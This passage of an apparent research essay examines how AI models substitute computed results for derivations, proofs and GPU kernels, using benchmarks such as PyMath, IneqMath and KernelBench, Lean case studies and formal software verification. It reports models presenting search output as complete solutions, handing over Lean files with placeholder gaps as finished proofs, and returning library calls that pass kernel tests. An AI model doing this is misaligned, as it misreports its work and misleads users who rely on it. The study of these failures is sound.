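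Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give an example in which this loop replaces the mathematics. The problem asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the product of one pair plus the product of another equals the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash began with algebra, calling the smallest number n and taking (n + 4)(n + 5) as the largest product. It then tried the three ways of pairing the other four numbers. One pairing gave a solution at n = 6, where 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11.

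There are 15 ways to form the pairs, so 12 remained. The model wrote a script that checked all 15 for each n up to some limit. The script returned three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model had it print the pairings, copied them into the solution and concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

They are the only solutions, but the script checked finitely many values of n and the question is about all of them. The missing step is short. The two products on one side of the equation use four of the six numbers, so their sum is at least

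n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2.

The product on the other side is at most (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. The difference between these two bounds is n² − 3n − 18 = (n − 6)(n + 3), which is positive when n > 6. No set that starts above 6 can work, so the script only has to check n = 1 to 6. If this argument came before it, the same script would complete a proof.

Another of their examples concerns a chess piece that moves like a king but must change columns on every move. It starts in a corner of a 7 × 7 board, and the question is how many cells it can visit without repeating one. o4-mini correctly answered 43. It offered a counting argument that gave no useful limit, asserted that a "sharper" one would, and mentioned a computer search as a way to find a path. A search can show that 43 is possible, since anyone can check the path it returns, but it can show that 44 is impossible only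 if it covers every path. A short argument rules out 44. Each move changes the column by one, so the piece alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns have 21 cells, so a path can include at most 22 cells from the odd ones, or 43 in total.

In both examples the model starts an argument, uses a search for the hard part, gets a plausible value and writes prose around it. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this tool-induced myopia, meaning that access to a tool narrows the model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. Their definition covers only cases where the model calls the tool correctly and the code runs without error, which excludes bugs as the cause. Weaker models often marked the switch to computation with a phrase such as "one numerically finds", while GPT-5 tended to replace the derivation with the output without saying so.

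Training can make this more likely. In the method that Payoungkhamdee and colleagues use, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the stored one and −1 if it does not. The training program then compares each attempt with others at the same problem, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a model makes four attempts:

| Attempt (invented example) | Final answer | Reward | Score within the group |
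|---|---|---|---|
| Complete derivation | right | 1 | 1 |
| Search with no argument | right | 1 | 1 |
| Sound derivation with a slip in the last line | wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Failed search | wrong | −1 | −1 |

Training reinforces a complete derivation and a bare search equally, and it discourages a nearly correct derivation as much as a failed search. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues trained small open models this way, but developers of commercial models may reward other things as well.

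### When code supports a derivation

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes several good ways to combine derivation and computation. In one geometry problem, the model first derives an equation that has no neat algebraic solution, and only then solves it by computer. In other cases, the model plans the whole solution in words and leaves the interpreter a long vector calculation that the model would probably get wrong by hand. Models also use code to explore a problem and test guesses before they have an argument. The risk of substituting computation for derivation seems highest during exploration, because it can end with a convincing guess and no argument.

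The model has to reduce a claim about every n to a finite check before a program can settle it. The bound does this in the six-integer problem.

*Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) distinguishes using code as a calculator within an argument from writing an algorithm that solves the problem. It attributes many model failures to using code in a way that doesn't suit the problem, rather than to weak reasoning.

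### Seven models with and without the tool

To measure the effect, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected competition problems from four existing sets and had GPT-5 select those for which Python code is helpful but not sufficient. The benchmark, PyMath, contains 1,679 problems with step-by-step reference solutions. They used 1,000 of them for evaluation and kept the rest for training. Seven models attempted the evaluation problems both with and without a code interpreter.

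Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems the model answers correctly. The other three measures assess how the model reached its answer, and they cover only solutions whose final answer is right. The miss rate is the share of steps in the reference solution that are absent from the model's solution. The win rate is how often GPT-5 preferred a version's solution in the paired comparison described earlier. The step score comes from a process reward model, a model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps to judge solutions step by step.

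The results, in per cent, with the figure without the tool first:

| Model | Right answers | Reference steps missing | Win rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 54.4 → 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 49.0 → 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 56.0 → 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
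| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 52.7 → 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 54.6 → 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 52.4 → 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

Average accuracy rose by 5.5 points, but most of the gain came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The other five models gained 1.3 points on average, and GPT-4.1-mini got slightly worse. The miss rate rose by only 2.6 points, though it rose for all seven models.

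A valid solution can take a different route from the reference and lack many of its steps, so a miss rate of 46.2% without the tool does not mean that nearly half of the reasoning was absent. The difference between the two versions is more informative, but the tool may not explain all of it. Each version counts only where its answer was right, and the tool-using versions solved more problems. If those extra problems were harder, they could account for part of the rise.

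With the tool, nearly all the models also made more errors of logic, assumption and strategy, and fewer in algebra and arithmetic. This fits the examples, where the calculations are right but don't support the conclusion. The share of solutions with no errors fell.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also grouped solutions by how many times the model ran code, from 0–3 to 12 or more. For most models, solutions with more runs omitted more reference steps, and GPT-5 more often preferred the version written without the tool. The miss rates are hard to interpret because harder problems probably lead to both more runs and weaker arguments. This affects GPT-5's preferences less because they compare two solutions to the same problem. The length and complexity of the code did not correlate significantly with the miss rate.

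### Why the usual scores miss the fault

On final-answer accuracy, Gemini's three sets would earn full marks with or without the bound.

A step-by-step score has a different weakness. It rates the steps a solution contains, so a missing step may not lower the score. In the six-integer solution, the script did return three sets, and the printed pairings do satisfy the equation. A scorer could accept both steps without noticing that nothing in the solution rules out larger values of n.

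The average step score did fall from 76.7% to 71.1%, so it captured some of the change. But without the tool, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.0% and GPT-5 only 57.5%, even though GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to such scorers handling long solutions poorly when a model corrects itself. The step score is therefore a poor way to rank models, though it may still be useful for comparing two versions of the same model.

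### Results in the other direction

GPT-5 preferred Claude Opus 4's tool-using solutions 58.6% of the time. For o4-mini, the split was 50.9% to 49.0%, practically a tie. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini were also the two models whose accuracy improved most with the tool, so the tool may have helped them find real solutions as well as shortcuts.

The other measures give a different result. Both models missed more reference steps with the tool, and Claude Opus 4's step score fell by 20.1 points, the largest drop of any model. One possible reason for the difference is that the judge averages its severity ratings for the four types of error, so using code to remove an arithmetic mistake can outweigh a somewhat weaker argument. Another possibility is that Claude Opus 4's solutions without the tool were not very good.

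One limitation is that GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the seven models under test. It selected the problems, compared the solutions, identified missing steps and classified errors. Each comparison was between two versions of the same model, so a general bias towards GPT-5's own style would not obviously favour either version. But GPT-5 could still miss the kinds of gap it leaves in its own solutions.

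The selection of problems was also imperfect. Two of the researchers independently labelled a random sample of 40 problems. Among those that GPT-5 had classified as helped but not solved by code, both researchers agreed with the classification for 76.2%. Code may be enough to solve some of the others, in which case a computed solution is not a fault.

The researchers also read 70 solutions themselves and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them, or about 38. This figure doesn't estimate how common the fault is overall, because they read only solutions with a right answer that the judge had ranked below the version without the tool and in which the step scorer had found errors. From these they took the ten with the highest miss rates for each model. Even with all these warning signs present, the automatic measures were wrong almost half the time.

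### Did the problems ask for a derivation?

Whether these solutions are substitutions depends on what the models had to deliver. The appendix to *From Proof to Program* includes the prompts for selecting problems, judging solutions and creating training data, but not the one given to the seven models. The task in its three example problems is to find "all the sets", "the maximum number of cells" and "the largest integer k", and none of the problems contains the word "prove".

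The setting may still imply a derivation. An olympiad problem with the instruction "determine all" normally requires an argument that the list of solutions is complete. But PyMath also includes problems from the AIME, an American competition that grades only the final number. A model that computes an AIME answer has met the competition's requirement, so medium(o), in the terms used earlier, is 1.

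So the experiment is good evidence that a code interpreter can change how a model reasons, but weaker evidence that models disregard a request for a derivation. Two studies from 2025 help with the second point because they did ask for rigorous solutions. In one of them, *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave 11 models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Their prompt asked for every step of the proof and warned that "It does not suffice to merely state the result."

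A code interpreter makes it easier to give a computed answer in place of a derivation, but the models did this without one. They often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general. Many also boxed a final answer even when the problem had none. One problem asked for all positive integers k with a certain property, with proof. QwQ correctly worked out that these were the even numbers, but then boxed only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues link the habit of boxing answers to reinforcement learning that bases its reward on a boxed answer.

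The other study, *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), has a benchmark called IneqMath that turns inequality proofs into questions with short answers. For example, instead of asking for a proof that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b, a question may ask for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds. Trying a = b = 1 suggests C = 2, which is correct. The derivation expands (√a − √b)², which is never negative, to get the inequality.

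The prompt asked for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". One LLM judge checked the answer, and four others looked for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, improper approximations and calculation errors. A solution had to pass all five. On the 200 test problems, the difference between finding the answer and justifying it was very large:

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps |
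|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

Averaged across all 29 models, 85.0% of solutions had a logical gap, 59.7% generalised improperly from examples, and only 6.8% had a calculation error. The judges agreed well with human labels overall, but on the development problems about 14% of the solutions they flagged for generalising from examples were false alarms. The combined score is also strict because a solution must pass every judge. These caveats are too small to explain a drop from 71.5% to 6.0%.

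### Two repairs and what they cost

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two ways to make GPT-4.1 use code as support. The simpler one added a sentence after each problem telling the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically.

The other is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of solutions to favour one in each pair. The researchers generated the preferred solutions by giving GPT-4.1 the added sentence. To produce the rejected ones, they had it rewrite parts of these solutions to rely on the code's output and leave out reasoning. Both solutions in a pair kept the same intermediate and final results, so the model could not learn the preference from differences in correctness.

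| GPT-4.1 | Right answers | Reference steps missing | Wins against the ordinary tool-using version | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| Tool | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| Tool and added sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| Tool and preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The added sentence lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, most of what GPT-4.1 had gained from the tool. The paper describes the win rate as improving from 45.6% to 52.7%, but the first figure was measured against the version without the tool and the second against the ordinary version with it. The second figure should be compared with 50%, so the improvement is modest.

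Preference training worked better and did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered the step score by 2.6 points compared with the ordinary tool-using version. It also requires the ability to retrain the model. The instructions for writing the bad solutions suggested wording such as "the computation suggests", so the model may partly have learned to avoid such phrases. A judge could then prefer its solutions even if the underlying argument were not much better. Repeating the hand audit on the retrained model's solutions would help settle this, as would trying the method on a model other than GPT-4.1.

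### Can the models derive the answer?

A model that cannot find a derivation can offer little except a computed answer. In early 2025 this was a plausible explanation for many substitutions. The best model in *Proof or Bluff?*, the May version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 of 42 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0. The other seven models scored below 5%. Four experienced human judges graded the work, two per problem.

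*MathArena* (2025) found a similar divide a few months later. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best models on its competitions and outperformed the top 1% of human participants, but models scored below 40% on the proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

Models that were not yet public did much better on the same olympiad. An experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points with proofs in ordinary language, and The Decoder reports that it had no internet access, tools or code. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind also scored 35.

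In July 2026 several models reached full marks at the IMO. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports perfect scores for systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Xiaohongshu submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants got every point. The investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported the full 42 points for each.

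Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes one such test. The model had no tools and was told to write a rigorous, self-contained proof. It wrote four solutions to each of the six problems, and a panel of three other models accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one preselected solution to each problem and gave every one 7 out of 7.

Inability to write a derivation is therefore no longer a general explanation for leading models on problems of this level, and it wasn't a complete explanation in the earlier experiment either. Whenever GPT-5 rightly preferred the solution a model wrote without the tool, that model had shown it could argue the same problem better. But the olympiad results don show what a model does when it can either run a search or write a proof. Claude Opus 5 could not run a search, and its prompt told it to write a proof. Testing it on the same problems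 with a code interpreter, with and without that instruction, would show how much of the good behaviour depends on the lack of a tool and how much on the instruction.

Models' ability to write proofs also varies by subject. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had experts grade university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models came close to full marks where a standard procedure leads to the proof, as with some integrals, but had more trouble in parts of discrete mathematics that require constructing an object. In analysis, average scores could reach about 0.88, while fewer solutions met the stricter pass mark of 0.9. A model may thus write what looks like a complete derivation but leave out an essential part.

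Even complete proofs differ in how much they rely on computation. In *Proof or Bluff?*, nine of the 44 attempts at the geometry problem were correct, and all nine used lengthy algebra instead of geometric insight. These are valid proofs, but they would not satisfy a teacher who wanted a geometric argument. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences on 382 competition problems, comparing any two models only on problems that both had solved correctly and completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the least computation-heavy proofs, and GPT-5.6 Sol was best at using a technique that the prompt specified. Prompts could make proofs less computational, though correctness often fell moderately, and each model largely kept its own style.

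## Executable code where a formal proof was asked for

Formal proofs and programs are both code, so they are easy to confuse, especially in Lean, which people use to write both. A user who asks for a Lean proof may get a Lean file that compiles and runs but contains no proof.

### A function, a test and a theorem in one file

Lean uses the same language for definitions and proofs, as de Moura points out. One file can therefore hold a function that computes an answer, a test that runs the function and a theorem about it. For the odd-number claim, such a file could look like this:

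```lean
import Mathlib

-- a function
def oddSum : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => oddSum n + (2 * n + 1)

#eval oddSum 100   -- prints 10000

-- a test
#guard (List.range 1000).all fun n => oddSum n == n * n

-- a theorem and its proof
theorem oddSum_eq (n : Nat) : oddSum n = n * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [oddSum, ih]; ring
```

The function `oddSum` adds the first n odd numbers, and `#eval` runs it for n = 100. The `#guard` line runs it for every n from 0 to 999 and stops with an error if any result differs from n². This check does the same job as the Python loop. Only the theorem, proved by the usual induction, covers every n.

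The file would still compile without the theorem. For a function, compiling means roughly that the parts fit together, for example that the code never adds a number to a piece of text. A theorem compiles only if its proof establishes its statement, because Lean treats the statement as a type and checks that the proof is an object of that type. So a user who is told that "the Lean code compiles" still has to check that the file contains a theorem and read what it states.

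Proving something about a working function can still take substantial work. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that programmers often have to write code differently if they plan to prove something about it. For instance, a proof assistant may handle induction easily from one end of a list and badly from the other. The function above calls itself on the next smaller number, which matches the steps of an induction. If a model had written a loop with a running total, the proof would first need a statement about the total after each pass.

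### Degrees of substitution

A model that receives the request "prove it in Lean" can miss the mark by a lot or a little:

| What the user gets | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Python script | The claim holds for the cases that ran |
| Lean program with no theorem | The same |
| Lean theorem with a gap in its proof | The claim holds if the missing part does |
| Lean theorem settled by compiled code | A claim that a program can decide, if the compiled code is right |
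| Lean proof by sheer calculation | The claim itself, with little explanation |

The Python script and the Lean program without a theorem are plainly substitutions. *PastaLean* (Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil, 2026) describes a translator that converts Python into Lean by fixed rules. If the Python code includes a contract, a condition its output must meet, the translator also produces a Lean theorem, but a person or a model still has to supply the proof where automation fails. Gupta and colleagues chose fixed rules because a language model might correct a faulty Python program while translating it, and the proof would then be about a different program.

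Lean makes it easy to leave gaps in a proof. If a model writes `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. Using `sorry` as a temporary placeholder is normal. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a 2025 project in which Claude Code first stated each theorem with `sorry` and tried to prove it in a later step. The placeholder becomes a substitution if the model hands over the file as finished. A model can also assume the missing part as an axiom, which produces no warning. The command `#print axioms` reveals both kinds of gap because it lists everything a theorem assumes without proof.

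Compiled code can turn the test in the file above into a theorem:

```lean
theorem oddSum_small : ∀ n < 1000, oddSum n = n * n := by
  native_decide
```

Here `native_decide` compiles a program that checks the thousand cases, runs it, and accepts the theorem if the program returns "true". A related command, `decide`, has Lean's checking core evaluate the cases itself, which is usually much slower. Neither can prove the claim for every n. `native_decide` is a sensible choice for a large finite calculation, but the result then depends on the compiler as well as the checking core.

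### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, presents a short piece of Lean code that appears to prove the theorem and gets the check marks that normally indicate a correct proof. The company found the trick while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

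Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but this proof of it contains no number theory. It relies on a function that extracts part of a text. Lean had a logical definition of that function for use in proofs and separate compiled code for running it. For one extreme input, the logical definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave a non-empty one. The proof established the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second with `native_decide`. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from such a contradiction, so the same method would also "prove" that the theorem is false.

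Lean's checking core worked correctly, but it took the compiled program's result as an axiom. `#print axioms` shows this by listing one axiom beyond the three standard ones. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. This repaired only one function, so anyone who uses `native_decide` still relies on the other compiled functions in the proof agreeing with their definitions.

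The genuine formal proof passes the same check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked on the proof largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, according to Anthropic, and a separate program confirmed that its statement of the theorem matches the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

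Proved programs can also fail because of faults in the software they run on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reports that generated inputs exposed a buffer overflow, a dangerous memory error, in a test of a verified Lean version of the compression library zlib. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

Gupta and colleagues allow for this difference by translating each Python program into two Lean versions, a "provable twin" that uses exact real numbers and a "runnable twin" that uses floating-point numbers, the approximations that processors work with. In exact arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, but Python evaluates `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` as false. A theorem about the provable twin may therefore fail for the program that runs. Lists can cause a similar mismatch. In Python, two names can refer to the same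 list, so a change made through one name shows up under the other. The default translation treats the two as separate copies, though an optional mode handles shared lists correctly. Tests are therefore still needed to connect the proof to the Python program. Gupta and colleagues tested the translation on three sets of programming problems, and at least 97% of the numerical test cases passed in each set.

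### A checked proof without the idea

A Lean proof can have no gaps and use no compiled code and still leave a mathematician dissatisfied. The blog post *comparing formal proofs of aime_1984_p1*, by betaveros, examines such a proof, which a model similar to GPT-3 wrote in 2022. The problem, from the 1984 AIME, is to find a₂ + a₄ + … + a₉₈, given a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which each term is one more than the term before it and the first 98 terms add up to 137.

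The neat solution pairs neighbouring terms. Let E be the sum of the even-numbered terms and O the sum of the odd-numbered ones. Each of the 49 terms in E is one more than the term before it, so E = O + 49. All the terms add up to 137, so E + O = 137. Adding the two equations gives 2E = 186, so E = 93.

The model's proof contains no pairing. It expands the two sums into lists of 98 and 49 terms, and rewrites every term as a starting value a₀ plus a whole number. Adding up the whole numbers one at a time gives

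98a₀ + 4851 = 137

49a₀ + 2450 = E.

The first equation gives 49a₀ = −2357, and the second then gives E = 93. The developers of the model called its proof "rather short", and betaveros found an even shorter one with only four commands. But those commands trigger hundreds of small rewriting steps when Lean runs them, so the length of a Lean proof is a poor guide to how simple its argument is.

The pairing argument also covers more cases, since it gives E = (S + m)/2 for any 2m terms with a total of S, whereas the expansion works only because the number of terms is fixed at 98. Still, a user who asked for a Lean proof of this problem got one, so medium(o) is 1. The Lean proof would be a substitution only if the request called for the idea, as with the derivations in the previous section. The example is also old, and betaveros does not treat it as evidence about current models.

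### How often does it happen?

No study appears to have measured how often models return a program when a user asks for a formal proof. The nearest measurements compare models' ability to compute answers with their ability to write proofs.

The Lean version of the AIME problem already contains the number 93, so the 2022 model did not have to find it. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, call this "Easy Mode". In their "Hard Mode", the file has two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof. They report that leading language models gave the right answer to more than 80% of problems in a set where formal provers solved under 10%. Their own system used one open model to find answers and another to prove them. It solved 19 of the 340 problems that have a Hard Mode version in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. A model that is much better at finding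 answers than at proving them can often fill the first gap, and then has a strong incentive to leave `sorry` in the second.

Software showed a similar gap. Amrollahi and colleagues gave successive Claude and OpenAI models 20 programming tasks from Verina, a benchmark with Lean specifications. The models wrote code that passed the tests far more often than they proved that the reference code met its specification. The difference was at least 75 percentage points, even though the newest model was Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026.

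A system that formalises Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't have that limitation in general. But Claude did so using a team of agents and about six billion tokens of output, far more than a single reply to a prompt involves. These results also don't show what a model does when it can produce either a program or a proof. To find out, researchers would have to ask for formal proofs in ordinary words, provide both Python and Lean, and sort the outputs into categories like those in the table.

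### Tests and proofs in software

The same choice arises when someone wants to know whether a program is correct. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) describes proofs as "forall" claims and tests as "exists" claims. A proof shows that the program is correct for every input within the proof's scope, whereas a failing test shows that it goes wrong on at least one input.

Tests miss many errors in practice. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) took 500 real issues in public Python projects from a widely used coding benchmark. For each, their system produced a formal specification, a fix and a proof that the fix met the specification. When they evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 on the same issues, about a quarter of its fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input.

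A correct formal specification raised the share of issues the model resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write its own specification and verify its code against that, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Ma and colleagues also give audit failure rates of 51% for resolved issues and 92% for unresolved ones. Both are higher than the 44% overall failure rate implied by the first figure, so they must come from a different set of specifications or a stricter standard.

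The usual fault was a specification that covered only part of the required behaviour. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The correct specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each side. Without the second condition, a box ten times too large would also pass, and Lean would accept the proof.

The proofs also don't apply directly to the projects' own code, because that code is in ordinary Python and the proofs are about versions written in more restricted languages. For the reference fixes, Ma and colleagues therefore tested the two versions against each other by running both on at least 100,000 generated inputs. An agent first had to translate the Lean versions back into Python, and the researchers consider this translation the weakest part of the guarantee.

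In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deliberately combine code and formal proof in executable specifications. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. A declarative specification states that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. An executable specification is a small program that takes a list and a result and returns "true" or "false". A theorem states that the two specifications always agree, so running the program on a test case also tests the declarative one.

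Wang and colleagues produced such specifications for 3,037 programming problems. They initially left the proofs as `sorry` placeholders and relied on tests and LLM judges. When they later tried to prove that the declarative and executable versions agreed, they found errors in 31 problems that had passed both checks. In 19 of these, the error was in the declarative version, which the tests never ran. Proving agreement cannot reveal a misunderstanding that both versions share, and experts who reviewed 300 of the problems found nine errors of that kind.

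Based on these numbers, tests and judges seem to have been good enough for most of this work, and they required few enough resources to use in training. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B on examples and then rewarded it for specifications that behaved correctly when run. The share of problems for which it produced an acceptable specification within four attempts rose from 14.3% to 84.3%.

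Tests are weaker evidence when the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, gave three models ten coding tasks, each with deliberately conflicting rules. One task was a shop's checkout with free shipping from $50 and a rule that adding items must never lower the total. A $49.99 basket costs $54.98 with shipping, but a $50.00 basket costs $50.00, so no program can follow both rules. Every program broke at least one rule but passed all of its own tests, which numbered between 18 and 745. Because the conflicts made breaking a rule unavoidable, the result doesn't measure how often models make errors on ordinary tasks. It does show that many passing tests may only confirm the model's own reading of the request. Shashank notes that this weakness is more serious in proofs, because a proof of the wrong property gives false assurance about every input.

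### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem replaced tests with proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and watch for crashes. The project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

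A fuzz test tries one input at a time, while the matching theorem covers every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs run to 180 million lines and are written for Rocq, another proof assistant. OpenNET adds that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

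According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to 239 entry points, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The theorems rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, but they don't establish that the libraries are correct. An image decoder that turned every picture into a blank image could satisfy them, unless its fuzz test included an assertion about the picture.

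Because these proofs are about the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. Keles counts this as an advantage, and it would avoid the kind of mismatch behind the false Fermat proof. But the models of the processor and operating system still have to be accurate. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

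A case from cryptography supports that advice. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project to verify in Lean all the core "chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug was found in SP1 Hypercube, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the proofs had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

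### Who needs which medium

OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics manuscripts included papers in ordinary mathematical prose, Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Xena counted about 290 papers with Lean code, which leaves about 430 without any. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal version may contain errors. Readers have to check the arguments in those papers themselves. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI's solutions to ten long-standing problems, released in August, also came with a repository of Lean code.

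The prose is for people who want to understand a result and build on it. OpenAI promises better exposition in future releases and plans to fund workshops on understanding major AI-produced results. A Lean proof can be correct without helping anyone understand the result. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, who still had small doubts about one of his own theorems, challenged others to formalise it. The team that did so verified and even simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it, according to de Moura.

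A checked proof is most useful to someone who needs to rely on a result but doesn't need to follow the argument. zkSecurity, a security firm, describes the Lean proof in one of its examples as 20 lines of "cryptic code" that serve only to satisfy the checker. People read the specification above it, which can also take work. In the Galois project, more than 60% of the Lean code consisted of definitions, and Lean cannot check whether a definition captures what its author meant. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal used Claude to formalise the main theorems behind a new cryptographic compiler, as an extra check on arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed. Dalal does not consider this a suitable substitute for a thorough review.

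Running code is the better medium for someone who wants a number or is looking for bugs. Keles points out that a person can read a bug report and confirm it, which is much harder with a claim that a program has no bugs. Researchers at Anthropic built an agent that guesses what properties code should have, then tests them on many generated inputs. It found bugs in the Python libraries NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, and developers have fixed several.

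Writing a formal model can be a good way to find bugs, even if nobody completes a proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of Anthropic's software toolkits, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, add that developers can run such a model as a reference for testing the real program. But they caution that this does not establish that the code is correct, so it would not satisfy a user who had asked for a proof.

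## Library calls where a GPU kernel was asked for

GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, do most of the computation in modern AI systems. A developer who needs a faster kernel can ask a model to write one. The model may instead return code that calls an existing library. That code runs, gives the right numbers and passes its tests, but it contains no new kernel.

### What the request involves

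PyTorch is a Python library for building neural networks. Its operators, such as `torch.matmul` for multiplying matrices, run GPU kernels that experts have already written, some of them in cuBLAS, a library from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In a typical task, the model receives a short PyTorch program, called the reference, and has to write new GPU kernels that compute the same thing faster. It uses either CUDA, NVIDIA's low-level programming system, or Triton, which resembles Python and handles some of the hardware details.

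The existing routines are already fast, so much of the possible gain comes from fusion, which means combining several operations into one GPU kernel. Suppose a program applies three operations in turn to each of n numbers. PyTorch normally runs a separate kernel for each operation. Each kernel reads n numbers from memory and writes n back, so the three make 6n transfers. A fused kernel reads each number once, applies all three operations and writes the result, which takes 2n transfers. If memory traffic limits the speed, the fused version can be up to three times as fast.

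KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford researchers, has 250 such tasks. Level 1 contains 100 single operations, Level 2 contains 100 short sequences of operations that a model could fuse, and Level 3 contains 50 complete neural networks. A solution counts as correct if its outputs match the reference's on random inputs, within a small tolerance. Its speedup is the reference's running time divided by its own. A call to PyTorch's own routine passes this test and has a speedup of about 1.

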